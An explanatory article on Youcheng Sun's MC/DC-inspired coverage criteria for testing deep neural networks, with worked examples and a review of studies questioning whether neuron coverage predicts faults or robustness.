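# Youcheng Sun's coverage criteria for neural networks and the debate over whether neural coverage is meaningful

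## Test coverage and Sun's four criteria

Coverage criteria for neural networks are rules for judging how thoroughly a set of test inputs has exercised a network. Each criterion lists internal behaviours of the network, such as a particular neuron switching on, and the tester counts how many of these the tests trigger. The idea comes from software engineering. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the computer scientist Youcheng Sun, then at the University of Oxford, introduced four such criteria with Huang and other colleagues. They adapted them from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a standard for avionics software. A journal version, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, followed in 2019. In three papers published in 2019 and 2020, critics argued that coverage of this general kind is weak evidence of whether tests find faults or whether a network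 is robust.

### Why testers measure coverage

Testers cannot run a program on every possible input, so they pick a finite set of inputs, called the test suite, and need a way to decide when it is good enough. A coverage criterion lists the things the suite must exercise, and the coverage score is the share it exercises. A structural criterion takes its list from the program's internal structure, such as its statements or branches.

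The reasoning behind this is clearest in aviation. In the NASA guide *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) describe coverage as "a measure, not a method or a test". They explain that engineers first write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. Code that no test reached may do something the requirements don't call for. But full coverage doesn't show that the program meets its requirements, because a requirement the programmers forgot to implement has no code to cover.

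The simplest structural criterion is statement coverage, which requires every statement to run at least once. It is easy to satisfy but misses many errors. Hayhurst and colleagues give a short program containing the condition "x > 1 and y = 0", and a single input that runs every statement in the program. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", that input would not have revealed the error, because the result would have been the same.

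MC/DC looks inside such expressions. A decision is the whole true-or-false expression, and its conditions are the parts that "and" and "or" join together. For every condition, the suite must show that changing this condition changes the decision independently of the others. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4), for which four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
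|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and the decision differs too, so that condition can change the decision on its own. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 for c ≠ 4. Tests 1 and 2 alone make every condition, and the decision, both true and false. But all three conditions change between them, so a tester can't tell which one changed the decision.

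MC/DC is attractive because it requires far fewer tests than trying every combination of inputs. A decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests in general, while trying every combination takes 2^n. For an expression with 36 inputs, that is 37 tests against about 69 billion, which would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second. The NASA guide cites a survey of software from five airborne systems that found two expressions with 36 or more conditions. DO-178B, the guidance under which the US Federal Aviation Administration usually approved airborne software at the time, required MC/DC only for the most critical class, level A. Sun and colleagues credit NASA with inventing the criterion, but Chilenski and Miller, at Boeing and Rockwell, wrote about it in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (1994), seven years before the NASA guide.

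### From statements to neurons

A feedforward neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by weights fixed in training, then adds the products and a constant, called the bias, to get a sum u. In the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, an activation function turns u into the neuron's output v. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets v to u if u is zero or more and to 0 otherwise. In a classifier, the output neuron with the largest value determines the label.

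The code that does this arithmetic has almost no branches, and what the network has learned is stored in its weights, so statement coverage is useless here. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) fed ten randomly picked inputs to each of fifteen networks and executed 100% of the code every time. They proposed neuron coverage (NC) instead, which is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test suite.

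*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) refined the idea with five criteria, three of which depend on the range of values each neuron takes on the training data.

- KMNC (k-multisection neuron coverage) cuts each neuron's training range into k equal sections and gives the share of sections that the tests hit.
- NBC (neuron boundary coverage) gives the share of regions above and below those ranges, two per neuron, that the tests reach.
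- SNAC (strong neuron activation coverage) is the same measure for the upper regions only.
- TKNC (top-k neuron coverage) gives the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on some input.
- TKNP (top-k neuron patterns) counts the different combinations of top-k neurons, taken across all layers, that the tests produce.

DeepGauge has no test generator of its own. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that Ma and colleagues raised their coverage scores by adding inputs generated by existing adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly so that the network gets it wrong.

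Sun and colleagues had two complaints about these criteria. One was that NC is too easy to satisfy, because a handful of inputs from the training data can bring it to 100%. How far that holds depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. Sun's group counts a neuron as active as soon as u reaches zero. In one experiment, Pei and colleagues set the threshold at 0.75 and rescaled outputs to run from 0 to 1 where layers had different ranges. Ten inputs never brought coverage above 34%, and all 10,000 MNIST test images of handwritten digits brought it to only between 58% and 84% in their three digit-recognition networks.

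The other complaint applies whatever the threshold. NC and most of the DeepGauge criteria measure neurons one at a time and ignore how one layer affects the next. (TKNP does combine layers, but it only records which neurons were most active together, and Sun's comparison omits it.) If neurons in deeper layers represent more complex features of the input, built from simpler ones, then a tester should want to see the simpler features influence the complex ones, not just see each of them appear.

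### The four criteria

Sun and colleagues start from the idea that a neuron combines the neurons that feed it, much as a decision in a program combines its conditions. They treat a neuron in layer k + 1 as a decision and each neuron in layer k that feeds it as one of its conditions. A decision or condition can also be a group of neurons, which they call a feature; a single neuron is the smallest possible feature. Tests must cover pairs, each made of one condition and one decision in adjacent layers. Covering a pair needs two inputs, x1 and x2, between which the condition changes, the decision changes, and no other neuron in the condition's layer switches on or off.

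In a program a change is simply true becoming false or the reverse. Numbers leave more room, so there are two definitions.

A neuron's sign for a given input is +1 if u = v and −1 otherwise. For a ReLU, u = v when u is zero or more, so a neuron at exactly zero counts as active. A group of neurons undergoes a sign change between x1 and x2 if every neuron in it changes sign, and keeps its sign if none of them does. A group in which only some neurons change sign satisfies neither definition.

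The tester defines what counts as a value change by supplying a value function g, which returns true when a difference is big enough to matter. For a single neuron, g might require u to change by at least d, or the ratio of its two values to be above d or below 1/d. Sun and colleagues' only restriction on g is that it should be quick to compute.

Combining the two kinds of change gives the four criteria, SS, SV, VS and VV. The first letter describes the change in the condition and the second the change in the decision, with S for sign and V for value.

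| Criterion | Condition in layer k | Other neurons in layer k | Decision in layer k + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| SV | changes sign | keep their signs | keeps its sign, changes value |
| VS | keeps its sign, changes value | keep their signs | changes sign |
| VV | keeps its sign, changes value | keep their signs | keeps its sign, changes value |

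SS is the closest to MC/DC. VS is included because a decision neuron can change sign even when no neuron in the layer below does, if the values there have shifted. SV and VV are included because a network's label changes when the values in the layer just before the output change, and those values can change a lot without any neuron crossing zero. VV uses two value functions, one for the condition and one for the decision.

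For any criterion f among the four, a network N, a test suite T and a set O of pairs, the coverage score is

M_f(N, T) = (number of pairs α in O for which some x1, x2 in T satisfy f(α, x1, x2)) / (number of pairs in O).

This formula does not use the inputs' correct labels, so a suite can score 100% whether the network classifies all of the suite's inputs correctly or none.

### A worked example

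Sun and colleagues work through a toy network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first neuron of layer 2, which is the first hidden layer, is called n2,1, and the others are numbered the same way. All biases are zero. The weights from the two inputs are (4, 1) for n2,1, (0, −2) for n2,2 and (−1, 1) for n2,3. The weights from layer 2 are (2, −7, 1) for n3,1, (3, 6, −5) for n3,2 and (−1, 4, 9) for n3,3.

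For the input (0.1, 0), the sums in layer 2 are 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, 0 and −1 × 0.1 = −0.1. The ReLU replaces the negative sum with zero, so layer 2 outputs (0.4, 0, 0). The sums in layer 3 are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and −1 × 0.4 = −0.4.

For the input (0, −1), the sums in layer 2 are −1, 2 and −1, and the layer outputs (0, 2, 0). The sums in layer 3 are then −7 × 2 = −14, 6 × 2 = 12 and 4 × 2 = 8.

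| Value of u | n2,1 | n2,2 | n2,3 | n3,1 | n3,2 | n3,3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Input (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| Sign | changes | same | same | changes | same | changes |

The two inputs SS-cover the pair (n2,1; n3,1). The condition n2,1 and the decision n3,1 both go from active to inactive, while the condition's neighbours keep their signs. The neighbour n2,3 is inactive both times. The other neighbour, n2,2, rises from 0 to 2 but counts as active both times, because SS depends only on signs and zero counts as active. The inputs also cover (n2,1; n3,3), since n3,3 changes sign too.

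Other inputs to the same network illustrate value changes. Between (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1), n2,1 is again the only neuron in layer 2 to change sign, while n3,2 stays active but falls from 12 to 2.1. If the tester counts a factor of 5.7 as a significant change, these inputs SV-cover (n2,1; n3,2). Between (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), no neuron in layer 2 changes sign, but n3,3 drops from 8 to −0.5, which is the situation VS describes.

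### Comparing criteria by strength

Sun and colleagues rank criteria with a relation they call "weaker than". Criterion A is weaker than criterion B if every test suite that reaches full B coverage also reaches full A coverage.

Their Lemma 1 states that NC is weaker than SS. Suppose a test suite has full SS coverage. In a network with at least two hidden layers, every hidden neuron belongs to some pair, as the decision or as the condition. The suite covers that pair, so it contains two inputs between which both neurons in the pair change sign. One of these inputs gives the hidden neuron a sign of +1, which means the input activates it. The suite therefore activates every hidden neuron, and NC is 100%.

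This works for NC when the threshold is zero and a value of zero counts as active. It fails at a threshold like 0.75, because a neuron can change sign without its value reaching 0.75.

The converse is false. In the toy network, a suite containing only (0, −1) and (0, 1) reaches 100% NC but covers none of the nine SS pairs between the hidden layers. The first input activates n2,2, n3,2 and n3,3. The second gives sums of 1, −2 and 1 in layer 2 and 3, −2 and 8 in layer 3, so it activates n2,1, n2,3, n3,1 and n3,3. Together they activate all six hidden neurons. But all three neurons in layer 2 change sign between the inputs, and covering an SS pair requires one of them to change alone.

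The ranking of the DeepGauge criteria depends on the freedom to choose g. For example, NBC is weaker than SV if g is true exactly when the decision neuron exceeds its training maximum. SS has no value function to adjust, and NC is the only one of these criteria proved weaker than it. The relation also concerns only full scores. It doesn't establish which of two suites with partial scores is better, or whether a stronger criterion finds more faults.

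SS is stronger than NC but has many more requirements. One of the digit classifiers in Sun's paper has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons. For this network, NC has 67 + 22 + 63 = 152 requirements, while SS, with single neurons as conditions and decisions, has 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860. The SS figure counts only pairs between hidden layers, as Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) do in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*. The formula in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* also includes the input and output layers, and with 784 pixels and ten digits it gives 56,018. To reduce the number, Sun's group suggests keeping only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision, which would leave 850 of the 2,860.

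Safety coverage, at the other extreme, is far more demanding. It requires a test for every activation pattern, which is a combination of active and inactive neurons that the network can produce. A network with 152 hidden neurons could have as many as 2^152 patterns. SS is weaker than safety coverage, and Sun and colleagues present their criteria as a workable middle ground between safety coverage and NC.

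### Generating the tests

In avionics, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure the tests' coverage. Sun and colleagues also use their criteria to find new tests. An algorithm takes a pair that the suite hasn't covered and looks for inputs that cover it.

The new inputs then need an oracle, a rule that decides whether each test passes. Ideally a person would label every input, but that is too much work. Instead, a new input passes if the network gives it the same label as some correctly labelled input within a distance b, which the tester chooses. Two inputs within this distance that get different labels form an adversarial example. This oracle can only catch failures near data that someone has already labelled. The coverage criteria don't depend on it, so a tester could use a different one.

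One way to generate inputs is linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU network as a whole is not linear, but it becomes linear once the activation pattern is fixed, because each active neuron then passes on its sum and each inactive one passes on zero. The concolic (concrete and symbolic) version of the method starts by running the existing tests to find an input on which the condition neuron is close to zero. It copies that input's activation pattern and flips the signs of the condition and the decision, keeping the other signs in the condition's layer and all signs in earlier layers the same. A solver then searches for an input that produces the new pattern while minimizing the largest change to any single pixel. The solver finds such an input if one exists, but it does not try other patterns in the earlier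 layers, which might work when this one fails. Sun and colleagues recommend the method for small and medium-sized networks. It does not apply to activation functions such as the sigmoid, because fixing the activation pattern does not make them linear.

For larger networks they use gradient search. It takes an input x1 from the dataset and generates an initial x2 with the fast gradient sign method, a common attack that shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error. It then checks whether x1 and x2 cover the pair. If they don't, the algorithm moves x2 back towards x1 when too many other neurons have changed sign and further away otherwise, adjusting the step size as it goes. After a set number of steps without success, it tries the next x1. The search can handle networks with millions of neurons and other activation functions, but it is a heuristic,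 so it may fail to find a suitable pair of inputs even when one exists.

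## Studies that question neural coverage

On larger networks, Sun's group uses a gradient search that starts from an adversarial attack, and Ma and colleagues used attacks to raise their DeepGauge scores. When tests made this way expose errors, the tests may have reached behaviour that earlier tests missed, or the errors may appear simply because attacks are designed to cause them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued for the second explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*.

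### Coverage or adversarial search

A coverage criterion divides a network's possible behaviour into small regions, and a test suite scores higher the more of them it reaches. In a preliminary study, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these regions but very few natural samples. If adversarial examples are everywhere, an attack can find them whether or not it reaches new regions. Li and colleagues concluded that the faults others had credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search itself.

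This inference has a gap, because a network might fail on adversarial examples in two regions for different reasons. A developer would then learn more from a suite that reached both regions than from a suite that reached only one. The scarcity of natural samples is a harder objection to answer. If ordinary inputs reach few of the regions, testers can get a high score only by manufacturing inputs, often through attacks. Coverage and adversarial search then rise together, and only an experiment that changes one without the other can separate them. Two studies published in 2020 tried this, one by raising coverage inside an attack and the other by including attacks that held coverage down.

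### Raising neuron coverage inside an attack

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage (NC) improves a test suite. They wanted a suite to find defects, contain natural-looking inputs, and produce predictions spread across the classes, which they call output impartiality. If NC measures the quality of a suite, raising it should improve all three. They found no consistent improvement and concluded that testers should not blindly trust NC as a guide for generating tests.

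They worked with two standard attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit and looks for the smallest change that fools the network. To both they added a regulariser, an extra term that gives the search a second goal. With it, the Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes

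α·L + ‖δ‖ + λ·Σ div(out_l, U).

Here δ is the change to the image and ‖δ‖ is its size. L, weighted by α, gets smaller as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. The last term adds up, over the layers l, how far each layer's activations out_l are from a uniform distribution U, in which all neurons are equally active. Shrinking this term raises the activations of quiet neurons towards the average, which tends to raise NC. The experiments varied the last term's weight, λ, from 0 to 100,000.

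The eight networks were four digit classifiers, two classifiers of small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and two networks that steer a car from camera images. For each suite, the attack altered 100 images divided evenly among the classes. Different combinations of network, attack and settings produced 2,095 suites. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured each suite's NC at four thresholds and correlated it with the three qualities. Defect detection was the share of altered images that the network got wrong, which is the attack's success rate. They measured naturalness with two scores from research on image generation, and left the digit classifiers out of this measure because the scores don't suit handwritten digits. Impartiality was the entropy of the predictions divided by its maximum, so 1 means the predictions were evenly spread.

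This gave 64 possible correlations for each quality. The table counts the results, including those that were not statistically significant. "Favourable" means that the quality improved as NC rose, and "strong" means a coefficient of 0.7 or more in either direction.

| Quality | Favourable | Strongly favourable | Unfavourable | Strongly unfavourable | No value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 23 | 2 | 33 | 1 | 8 |
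| Naturalness | 20 | 1 | 44 | 10 | 0 |
| Output impartiality | 39 | 3 | 21 | 2 | 4 |

Strong support for NC is clearly rare, but these results don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that "higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects detected". Of the 56 coefficients for defect detection, 37 are weak, meaning closer to zero than 0.3, and the unfavourable ones include values as close to zero as −0.04. When the authors average the coefficients over the networks for each attack and threshold, seven of the eight averages fall between −0.08 and 0.10. The only strongly unfavourable coefficient, −0.83, comes from DenseNet121 at a threshold of zero, where coverage started at 96.46% and the regulariser never raised it by more than 0.06% of that figure.

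The abstract's claim about biased predictions is no better supported, since most of the correlations with impartiality are favourable. Impartiality is also related to attack success, because every suite starts with equal numbers from each class and the predictions tend to stay evenly spread when an attack fails. For one digit classifier under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the correlations with attack success at the four thresholds were −0.67, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.04. The correlations with impartiality were 0.77, −0.70, −0.76 and −0.02, similar in size but opposite in sign.

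The evidence of harm is strongest for naturalness, where ten strong correlations are unfavourable and one is favourable. The paper's conclusion is more qualified than its abstract. It mentions harm only to naturalness and to the spread of predictions, and states that NC is not useless.

In a separate experiment, raising NC skewed the network's predictions. The experiment started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and used the regulariser to raise the suite's NC by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of the network's predictions were the digit 8. Images of 8s tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the search could raise coverage by pushing other digits towards 8. This is one suite on one network, but it shows that a test generator can raise NC while making its tests less varied.

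It is harder to say that coverage itself caused the drop in attack success. Average success fell from 65% to 35% as λ went from 0 to 100,000, but the regulariser and the attack compete for the same pixels, so any second goal with enough weight might have had a similar effect. The study did not include a comparison with an equally heavy term unrelated to coverage, which would have helped to settle this. In the Carlini-Wagner version, the regulariser also competes with the term that keeps the change small, which could explain some of the loss of naturalness.

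Every suite also stays at 100 images. Testers usually raise coverage by adding tests and keeping the old ones, so they can't lose a failure they have already found. In this experiment, the search for higher coverage alters the images themselves, so an image that would have fooled the network may no longer do so. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about NC as a target for altering inputs than about NC as a measure of whether a growing suite is big enough.

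The regulariser can't fully explain NC's poor results, though. Harel-Canada and colleagues repeated the analysis on suites from two existing generators, DeepXplore and DeepTest, which tests self-driving networks. The only strong, favourable correlation was between NC and impartiality for DeepTest. But these suites had their own problems, including many driving scenes that had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels.

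### Coverage and robustness

Researchers also hoped that coverage would help make networks more robust, meaning harder to fool with small changes to the input. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) found little evidence that it did. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods, and retrained each separately on the adversarial examples from each method, which gave 100 networks in all. They compared eight coverage criteria with two measures of robustness using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank the networks in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed.

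NC had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with the CLEVER score, an estimate of the smallest input change that could make a network misclassify. It had no significant correlation with the other measure, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. The only positive correlation between coverage and robustness was a weak one for strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) on CIFAR-10.

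Dong and colleagues ran all the networks for a dataset on the same test images, so the differences in coverage come from the networks, not the test suites. A tester instead has one network and several possible suites. The study's retraining results are closer to practice. Adding adversarial examples to the test set raised coverage by different amounts for different networks, but larger increases in coverage were not associated with larger gains in robustness after retraining.

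Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, based their argument on an analogy with ordinary software. New tests raise coverage and expose bugs, and developers improve the program by fixing them. For a neural network, retraining takes the place of fixing bugs. If the analogy holds, adding coverage-raising examples to the training data should make the network steadily more robust.

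They tested this on eight networks and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photos from Google Street View. For each network they built 11 training sets. The first was the original, and each of the others added 250 adversarial images, chosen to raise coverage as much as possible. They then trained a network on each set and attacked the trained networks.

Coverage rose from set to set, but robustness went up and down. The authors compared 12 versions of the coverage criteria with 11 attack measures, such as the share of attacks that succeeded and how much an attack had to change the image. Every Kendall correlation coefficient lay between −0.4 and 0.4, and most were close to zero.

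One reason may be that the training sets differed so little. SVHN has 73,257 training images, so 2,500 more add only 3.4%. In the digit network whose results are plotted, the original training set already reached 100% NC at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, and several other criteria started above 98%. With so little room for coverage to rise, random differences between training runs could have hidden even a real effect on robustness.

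Yan and colleagues then compared PGD with DeepHunter, a tool that alters images at random and uses coverage to decide which ones to keep altering. Each method generated 1,000 images per network. PGD fooled the networks with 88.7% to 100% of its images, and DeepHunter with 61.7% to 94.4%. DeepHunter did better only on VGG-16, a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 94.4% to PGD's 88.7%. PGD's average distortion, measured by the largest change to any single pixel, was roughly 3 to 100 times smaller than DeepHunter's.

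The distortion figures exaggerate PGD's advantage. DeepHunter rotates and shifts images, which can change individual pixels a lot while leaving the object easy to recognize, and the authors acknowledge that their distance measure is not ideal for this reason. The success rates are also hard to compare, because PGD follows the network's gradient and DeepHunter does not, so the tools differ in much more than their use of coverage. Running DeepHunter with and without its coverage feedback would have been a fairer test of what coverage adds.

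Another experiment bears directly on Li's argument. The researchers modified a gradient-based attack to limit the change in coverage during its search, and it still succeeded almost 100% of the time on all the networks. This is good evidence that finding adversarial examples doesn't require higher coverage. It doesn't rule out that a suite with higher coverage would find a wider variety of faults, because the researchers didn't sort the successful attacks by cause.

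They also found that the number of top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) rose almost linearly as they added images, whether adversarial or ordinary, so it was hardly a better measure of test quality than the number of images.

Finally, they retrained the networks on examples from coverage-guided tools. Under a PGD attack, seven of the eight classified at most 1.1% of images correctly. The eighth, VGG-16, failed to train properly and was right about 10% of the time on everything, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Networks trained on PGD examples did much better under PGD, with accuracy between 9.6% and 50.6%.

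But PGD training didn't reliably help against the coverage-guided tests either. On SVHN, it lowered accuracy on those tests by about 5 percentage points, while coverage-guided retraining raised it by 5 to 7 points. Each kind of training mainly protected against its own kind of attack. The near-zero scores are therefore evidence that coverage-guided retraining doesn't give general robustness, but they don't show that it has no benefit. Yan and colleagues were also unsure whether another criterion might correlate well with robustness.

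### Whether single neurons carry meaning

Harel-Canada and colleagues also suggest why NC might fail. They point to visualizations in which neurons respond to mixtures of cats, foxes and cars, as evidence against Pei and colleagues' assumption that each neuron independently picks out a particular feature of the input. If a neuron stands for several unrelated things, a tester can't know from its activation which of them a test has exercised. Yan and colleagues similarly suggest that a network's meaning may lie in the whole pattern of activations rather than in whether individual neurons are on.

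This was the usual view at the time. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and explains it as two unrelated features that happened to end up in the same neuron. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged that explanation in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to the news site Newsroom America (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

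Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Cammarata retrained it with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. He calls all this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

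Other recent work on language models gives the idea some support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle a model's activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

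That result supports coverage less than it seems to, because the same neuron can still respond to unrelated inputs on different occasions. In Shone and Dunlap's study, one neuron helps a model produce the name "John" in two unrelated facts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A criterion that only recorded whether the neuron was in use would count it as covered after either prompt, even if the other use was never tested.

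A prediction also depends on many neurons together. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons must stay active in each of 23 open language models to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the required share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number required per token (the unit of text a model processes) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

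The case against treating neurons as meaningless mixtures is therefore stronger than it was in 2020, though much of the new evidence comes from language models, while the coverage experiments used image networks. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, that would not make NC a good predictor of faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image of a vehicle and a stop sign would activate both neurons and fully cover them, but the tester would still not know what the car does at a stop sign on an empty road.

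## Whether the criticisms apply to Sun's criteria

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured only NC. Yan and colleagues measured NC, the DeepGauge criteria and surprise adequacy, which scores how much a network's activations on a new input differ from those on its training data. Neither group measured any of Sun's four criteria (SS, SV, VS and VV). *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, classes these four as "path-wise" because they follow neurons across layers.

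NC's poor results don't show that SS fails, even though Lemma 1 ranks NC as weaker than SS. The lemma concerns only full scores, while a correlation describes how scores rise and fall across many suites, most of them with partial scores. If ten suites all have 100% NC, for example, NC can't correlate with anything because it never varies, but the suites' SS scores might range from 5% to 60% and follow the number of faults closely, or not at all.

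### What Sun's experiments found

Sun and colleagues trained ten fully connected digit classifiers, each with three to five hidden layers and an accuracy of at least 97%. They used linear programming to generate tests for pairs of single neurons, then counted how many of the resulting test pairs were adversarial examples.

| Criterion | Coverage reached | Adversarial share of test pairs |
|---|---|---|
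| SS | 86.7% to 100% | 5.8% to 18.9% |
| SV | 98.3% to 100% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| VS | 99.1% to 100% | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| VV | 93.9% to 100% | 4.5% to 21.1% |

The VV figures come from a looser test than the definition suggests, because Sun's group left the condition's value function unspecified to save time. If any change in the condition counts, two inputs that cover one VV pair also cover every other pair with the same decision, so the score is little help in identifying which condition mattered.

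For larger networks, they used gradient search. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it reached more than 90% SS coverage, and 84.36% of the tests were adversarial. On VGG16, a large network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, they sampled 2,000 pairs and used arbitrary groups of neurons as conditions. There, 10.5% of the tests were adversarial with groups of up to 0.1% of a layer, 13.6% with groups of up to 0.5%, and 14.6% with groups of up to 1%.

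They also tried a version of SV on VGG16 in which the decision had to exceed its highest value on the training data. This raised the adversarial share to 22.7%, but the largest change to any pixel averaged 3.49, far more than in the SS tests. A wrong answer on a heavily distorted image is weaker evidence of a fault, because the image may no longer match its label.

These experiments show that testers can reach high coverage and that the resulting tests include failures. They don't compare low-coverage and high-coverage suites on the same network, which is the comparison a tester would need. The share of failures also ranged from about 10% to 84% with the same criterion and search algorithm, so it must depend heavily on the network and the set-up. Nor does the number of failures show how many distinct faults the tests found. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*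 (2021) warns that many inputs usually fail for the same underlying reason, which makes simple counts of wrong predictions misleading.

### The missing control

Li's objection that adversarial search finds the failures credited to coverage applies more strongly to Sun's gradient search than to his linear programming method. Gradient search starts from an adversarial attack, so the network may already misclassify an input before the algorithm checks whether that input covers anything. Linear programming doesn't search for misclassified inputs, so any failures are a by-product. But it does minimize the change to a known input, and the oracle counts a changed label as a failure only when that change is small, so the method produces the kind of input on which this oracle can find failures.

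A control experiment could show how much coverage contributes to finding failures. It would run the same search from the same inputs, with the same limits on distance and time, but without a pair to cover. If it found as many failures, the coverage target would have added nothing. The journal version of Sun and colleagues' paper has no such control.

Sun's group compared two convolutional digit classifiers, one with 14,208 hidden neurons and the other with 1,536. Tests guided by sign-sign (SS) coverage were adversarial about 1.5% of the time for the larger network and about 7% of the time for the smaller. The group then attacked both networks with the fast gradient sign method alone, and the smaller network again did worse. They present this as confirmation of their result. But the second attack had no coverage target and still produced the same ranking, as one would expect from Li's argument.

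Li's argument also covers natural inputs. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarizes the argument as the claim that structural criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for misclassified natural ones. SS has far more requirements than NC, but Sun's digit classifiers were at least 97% accurate, so each misclassified at most 300 of the 10,000 validation images. If natural failures are too sparse to find with NC, SS's extra requirements are unlikely to help.

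Sun and colleagues answer that their criteria don't depend on this oracle. They used adversarial examples as a stand-in for bugs, and they write that the real purpose of coverage is to measure how many of the network's functions the tests exercise. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the criteria as an attack method, but it also means that the adversarial percentages can't be the main evidence for the criteria.

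They offer one experiment of this kind. They measured coverage on all the validation images of the digit 0, then added the 1s, the 2s, and so on through the 9s. NC was above 90% with zeros alone, while SS rose roughly in a straight line as they added digits. They concluded that SS is a good proxy for functional coverage.

However, the suite also grew from about 1,000 images to 10,000 as it became more varied. SS depends on pairs of inputs, and the larger suite contains roughly 50 million pairs instead of 500,000. SS might have risen just as much if every added image had been another image of a zero.

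### Whether a covered pair shows influence

The main argument for SS over NC is that SS captures cause and effect. Sun and colleagues describe a covered pair as evidence that the condition's change of sign independently affects the decision's sign. This works in MC/DC because the other conditions can only be true or false, so they don't change at all if their truth values stay the same, but a neuron's value can change a great deal while its sign stays the same.

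In the toy network, for example, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover the pair (n2,1; n3,1), and under SS, n2,1 counts as the cause of n3,1 switching off. The published weights are enough to calculate what happens when only one neuron changes. The third neuron in the layer, n2,3, outputs zero throughout.

| Case | Output of n2,1 | Output of n2,2 | Sum in n3,1 | n3,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | active |
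| Input (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | −14 | inactive |
| Only n2,1 changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | active |
| Only n2,2 changes | 0.4 | 2 | −13.2 | inactive |

Switching n2,1 off leaves n3,1 at zero, which counts as active. Raising n2,2 from 0 to 2 switches n3,1 off on its own. The criterion therefore counts n2,1 and n3,1 as a covered pair even though n2,2 caused the change in n3,1.

This example relies on the rule that zero counts as active, but the problem can occur without that rule. Real networks have biases, unlike the toy network. If n3,1 had a bias of 1, the two inputs would give it sums of 1.8 and −13, so they would still cover the pair. Switching off n2,1 alone would give a sum of 1, so n3,1 would stay active.

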